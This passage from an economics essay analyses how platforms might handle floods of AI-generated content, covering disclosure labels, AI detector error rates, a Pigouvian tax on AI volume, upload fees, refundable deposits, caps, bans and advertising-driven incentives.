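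Labels that depend on honesty also reward lying. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra let creators choose whether to admit using AI. Let v be the value of an AI item to a viewer who doesn't know its origin, and f the fraction of that value that remains once she does. The platform catches undisclosed AI with probability β. If it does, viewers discount the item by a further factor k because they feel deceived, and the creator pays a penalty p. Leaving out production costs, which are the same either way, and the platform's commission, the creator gets

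fv from disclosing, and β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v from concealing.

With v = 1 and the values the researchers use in their charts, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8, disclosing yields 0.5 and concealing yields 0.64 if viewers discount AI work by half and there is no penalty. A penalty of about 0.23 would be needed to make disclosing the better choice. If viewers discount AI work by only a fifth, disclosing yields 0.80 and concealing 0.78, so creators disclose without any penalty.

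Labels are less reliable where viewers care more about them. Creators whose audiences dislike AI most may work without it, but those whose audiences dislike it only moderately have good reason to use it and hide it.

Better detection would help, but even a small error rate can lead to many false accusations when AI items are rare. Wu, Zhang and Mehra cite studies from 2023 in which detectors were often less than 80% accurate. If a detector is right 80% of the time and 10% of uploads are AI-made, it flags 80 AI items and 180 human ones in every thousand uploads, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Newer software appears to do much better on long texts, since Pangram Labs' detector found almost no AI in books from before 2023. Short or heavily edited work is likely to remain harder to judge.

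Accurate labels can still make people miss things they would enjoy. Suppose a listener would value an AI song at 1 without a label and at 0.5 with one, and a human song at 0.8. The label makes her choose the human song. If she only expects AI songs to be bad, she loses 0.2 by following the label. If she cares that a person wrote the song, the label helps her avoid a choice she would regret. Experiments that only measure how much a label reduces engagement can't distinguish these two cases.

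In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang suggest labelling humans instead, using cryptographic proof that a person is behind an account. People could then stay within a verified part of the market, where AI content would cause little or no congestion. But this proof wouldn't show that the account's owner made the songs uploaded to it. It would be more useful for stopping one producer from opening a thousand accounts.

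### A tax on AI volume

Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms others by the amount of harm that one more unit does, which they call a Pigouvian tax. Zhang and Zhang derive such a tax from the pollution penalty in their model, β ln(1 + ηD), where β is now consumers' sensitivity to AI volume. Differentiating the penalty with respect to the volume D gives the harm from one more AI item, and so the tax:

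τ = βη / (1 + ηD).

They express this for a population of size 1, so a platform with a million consumers would multiply it by a million. If β is $2 and η is 0.001, the tax is:

| AI items on the platform | Harm to each consumer from one more | Tax on one more item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 cents | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 cents | $1,000 |
| 9,000 | 0.02 cents | $200 |
| 99,000 | 0.002 cents | $20 |

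The tax falls as AI volume grows because the harm from congestion grows only logarithmically, so a platform already flooded with AI content should charge almost nothing. The tax would stay constant if people searched by hand, and would at first have to rise with volume if the harm came from trial views being spread thinly across items. A platform would therefore need to know which kind of congestion it had before deciding whether the tax should rise, fall or stay constant as volume grows.

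The falling tax also creates a problem that the derivation doesn't address. Suppose each AI item brings $50 of benefits after costs, however many there are. With the numbers in the table, one more item does more than $50 of harm until there are 39,000 items, and less than $50 after that. At 39,000 the harm equals the benefit, as the tax rule requires, but this is the worst possible volume. Society would do best with either no AI items or more than about 215,000. The rule leads to a peak in welfare only if the benefit of an extra item falls faster than the harm it does.

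The tax is also too high by the model's own standards. Zhang and Zhang's planner adds up the penalty over all consumers, but in their utility function only buyers suffer from it. In the paper's baseline with AI, 48.2% of consumers buy something. At that level, counting only buyers would cut the tax by more than half.

Another problem is deciding what to tax. Zhang and Zhang propose taxing each unit of "algorithmic generation". Someone who generated twenty songs and uploaded the best would pay twenty times as much as someone who generated and uploaded only one, even though a congested platform needs creators to be selective. A charge on uploads avoids this, and if it applies to everyone, the platform doesn't need to detect AI.

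### Upload fees and refundable deposits

When producers share a fixed pool of revenue R and each item costs c to make, a fee F on each upload cuts the number of items from R/c to R/(c + F). If the pool is $1 million and a song costs $1 to make, a $9 fee would reduce the number of songs from a million to 100,000. Production would then cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, and the other $900,000 would go to the platform, which could spend it on better songs or lower prices.

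In the earlier example with perfect sorting, the best number of these songs was about 7,400. Reaching that number would take a fee of about $134 a song. A record label could easily afford this, but it is a lot for a teenager with a guitar. The fee would also shut out anything that listeners value highly but earns little. The accordion repair videos, which nobody makes for the money, would be even less likely to be made.

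A commission is a poor substitute for an upload fee. In the revenue-pool example, a 10% commission would only reduce the number of songs from a million to 900,000, because creators would pay nothing on songs that earn nothing. *The Impact of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (2024) describes a simulation in which the platform takes 10% of creators' revenue and subsidises human creators. Subsidies would help human creators stay, but the platform would have to know which creators were human.

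With a refundable deposit, the platform returns the money if an item does well in trial viewing. Suppose the deposit is $10, and the pass rates are those in the earlier example of trial viewing:

| Test views per upload | Expected loss on a good item | Expected loss on a poor item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | under $0.10 | over $9.99 |
| 100 | $2.10 | $8.70 |
| 10 | $3.50 | $6.00 |

A $10 fee would cost both uploaders the same, but the deposit mainly deters the second. It uses what uploaders know about their own work. Someone who has listened to her song and thinks it's good risks little, while someone who uploads a thousand songs without listening to them should expect to lose most of the money.

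The deposit is worst at separating good uploads from bad ones when there are so many that each gets only a few test views. It would help to correct this by deterring some uploads, which leaves more test views for the rest. It is more vulnerable to cheating than a fee, since a producer could use bots to fake the reactions needed for a refund. A producer might also lose the deposit on an unusual item that a few people would have loved but a general audience did not like, so the platform would have to test such items on viewers with suitable tastes.

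### Upload caps and bans

In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service lowered its cap on new titles to three a day per user "in order to help protect against abuse," Publishers Weekly reported. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing and expected the limit to affect very few publishers, who could ask for an exception.

New releases still nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They might have grown faster without the cap, and nobody has compared similar markets with and without one. But the cap seems too high to have much effect. Three books a day is over a thousand a year, far more than any human author writes. About 3,300 accounts publishing at that rate could produce all 300,000 books a month that Reimers and Waldfogel counted.

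With a tighter cap, say three books a year, someone who could generate a thousand novels would want to publish only the best. This would move the work of sorting from readers to producers. A fee has the same effect, but it favours people with money. However, a cap would treat good authors who write a lot like spammers, and spammers could open more accounts. It would work only if the platform could link accounts to real people.

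Bans on AI content go further, and part of their effect comes from how human creators respond. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art platforms that took opposite positions in early 2023. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated artwork.

The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) summarises the results. Activity on Lofter fell by more than 15% and stayed lower for at least six months, even though Lofter withdrew the tool within a month. Only 7% of creators' complaints were about how the tool worked. The rest reflected wider fears, chiefly about being replaced, low-quality images and copyright. On Graffiti Kingdom, uploads rose despite the loss of AI images. According to the summary, this increase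 lasted about two months, though the researchers' estimates over a longer period remain positive for six.

Popular artists, and those who also posted elsewhere, cut back most on Lofter. If popular artists tend to be the better ones, the number of good items (H in the feed precision formula) fell more than one would infer from the upload count. A platform can therefore make congestion worse without admitting more AI items, by convincing its best creators that it doesn't need them. But some of these artists may have moved their work to other sites, in which case viewers as a whole lost less than Lofter did.

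These results come from communities of artists who care deeply about authorship. Makers of cooking videos might react less. The study also measures uploads, not viewers' enjoyment, so it doesn't show that the ban improved what people saw. A ban also excludes AI images that viewers would have liked, and on the stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, that could have been a large loss.

### When a platform gains from admitting too much

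These remedies help only if platforms choose to use them, and a platform that earns money from advertising could profit from a mediocre feed. Suppose a viewer stops for the evening once she has seen three good videos. She watches 3.3 videos on average if feed precision is 90%, and 10 if it is 30%, so the worse feed shows her three times as many advertisements. If she had no alternative, the platform would earn the most by keeping precision just high enough that she didn't give up.

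The experiments suggest that viewers don't behave this way, at least in the short run. When Zeng and colleagues removed some of the most popular creators from people's feeds, people watched less. Total time also fell slightly when Wang, Lu and colleagues reserved a slot for new and little-known items. An ad-funded platform therefore loses some revenue when its feed gets worse.

When a feed gets worse, the platform probably loses less than its users do. If a viewer watches for an hour each evening out of habit, and the hour becomes half as enjoyable, a platform funded by advertising loses nothing until she changes her habit. A subscription service has more reason to care about her enjoyment, because she may cancel when the service is no longer worth its price, but its income doesn't fall until she does. In both cases, a rival with a better feed makes her more likely to leave, which brings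 the platform's interests closer to hers.

Advertisers can also push for stricter rules. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* cites research by Madio and Quinn on platforms that balance advertisers' wish for their ads to appear beside safe content against users' tolerance for ads. Removing more content pleases advertisers, but it may lead the platform to show more ads, which offsets some of the benefit to users.

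Revenue sharing gives a platform another reason to worry about poor AI content. Suppose a human-made video brings in $100 and costs $60 to make, an AI version brings in $70 and costs $5, and the platform keeps 30% of revenue. If the creator switches to AI, her profit rises from $10 to $44, but the platform's share falls from $30 to $21. In Wu, Zhang and Mehra's model, the platform's profit can fall as AI improves from a low level, because more creators adopt it to save money and the platform gets none of the savings.

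When AI videos add to total viewing instead of replacing better videos, the platform gains from each upload that attracts an extra hour. It doesn't bear the costs of the producers who compete for the same views. It therefore has little reason to reduce excess entry that wastes producers' money without making the feed worse, unless it can charge for access.

The platform's interest in honest labels is also limited. In Wu, Zhang and Mehra's model, once AI content is good enough, more accurate detection reduces the platform's profit, because viewers enjoy the same items less when they know AI made them. The platform then earns the most by setting no penalty for concealing AI use. Viewers who care about origin would want a penalty, but they would have trouble punishing the platform by leaving, since they wouldn't know what it had failed to tell them.
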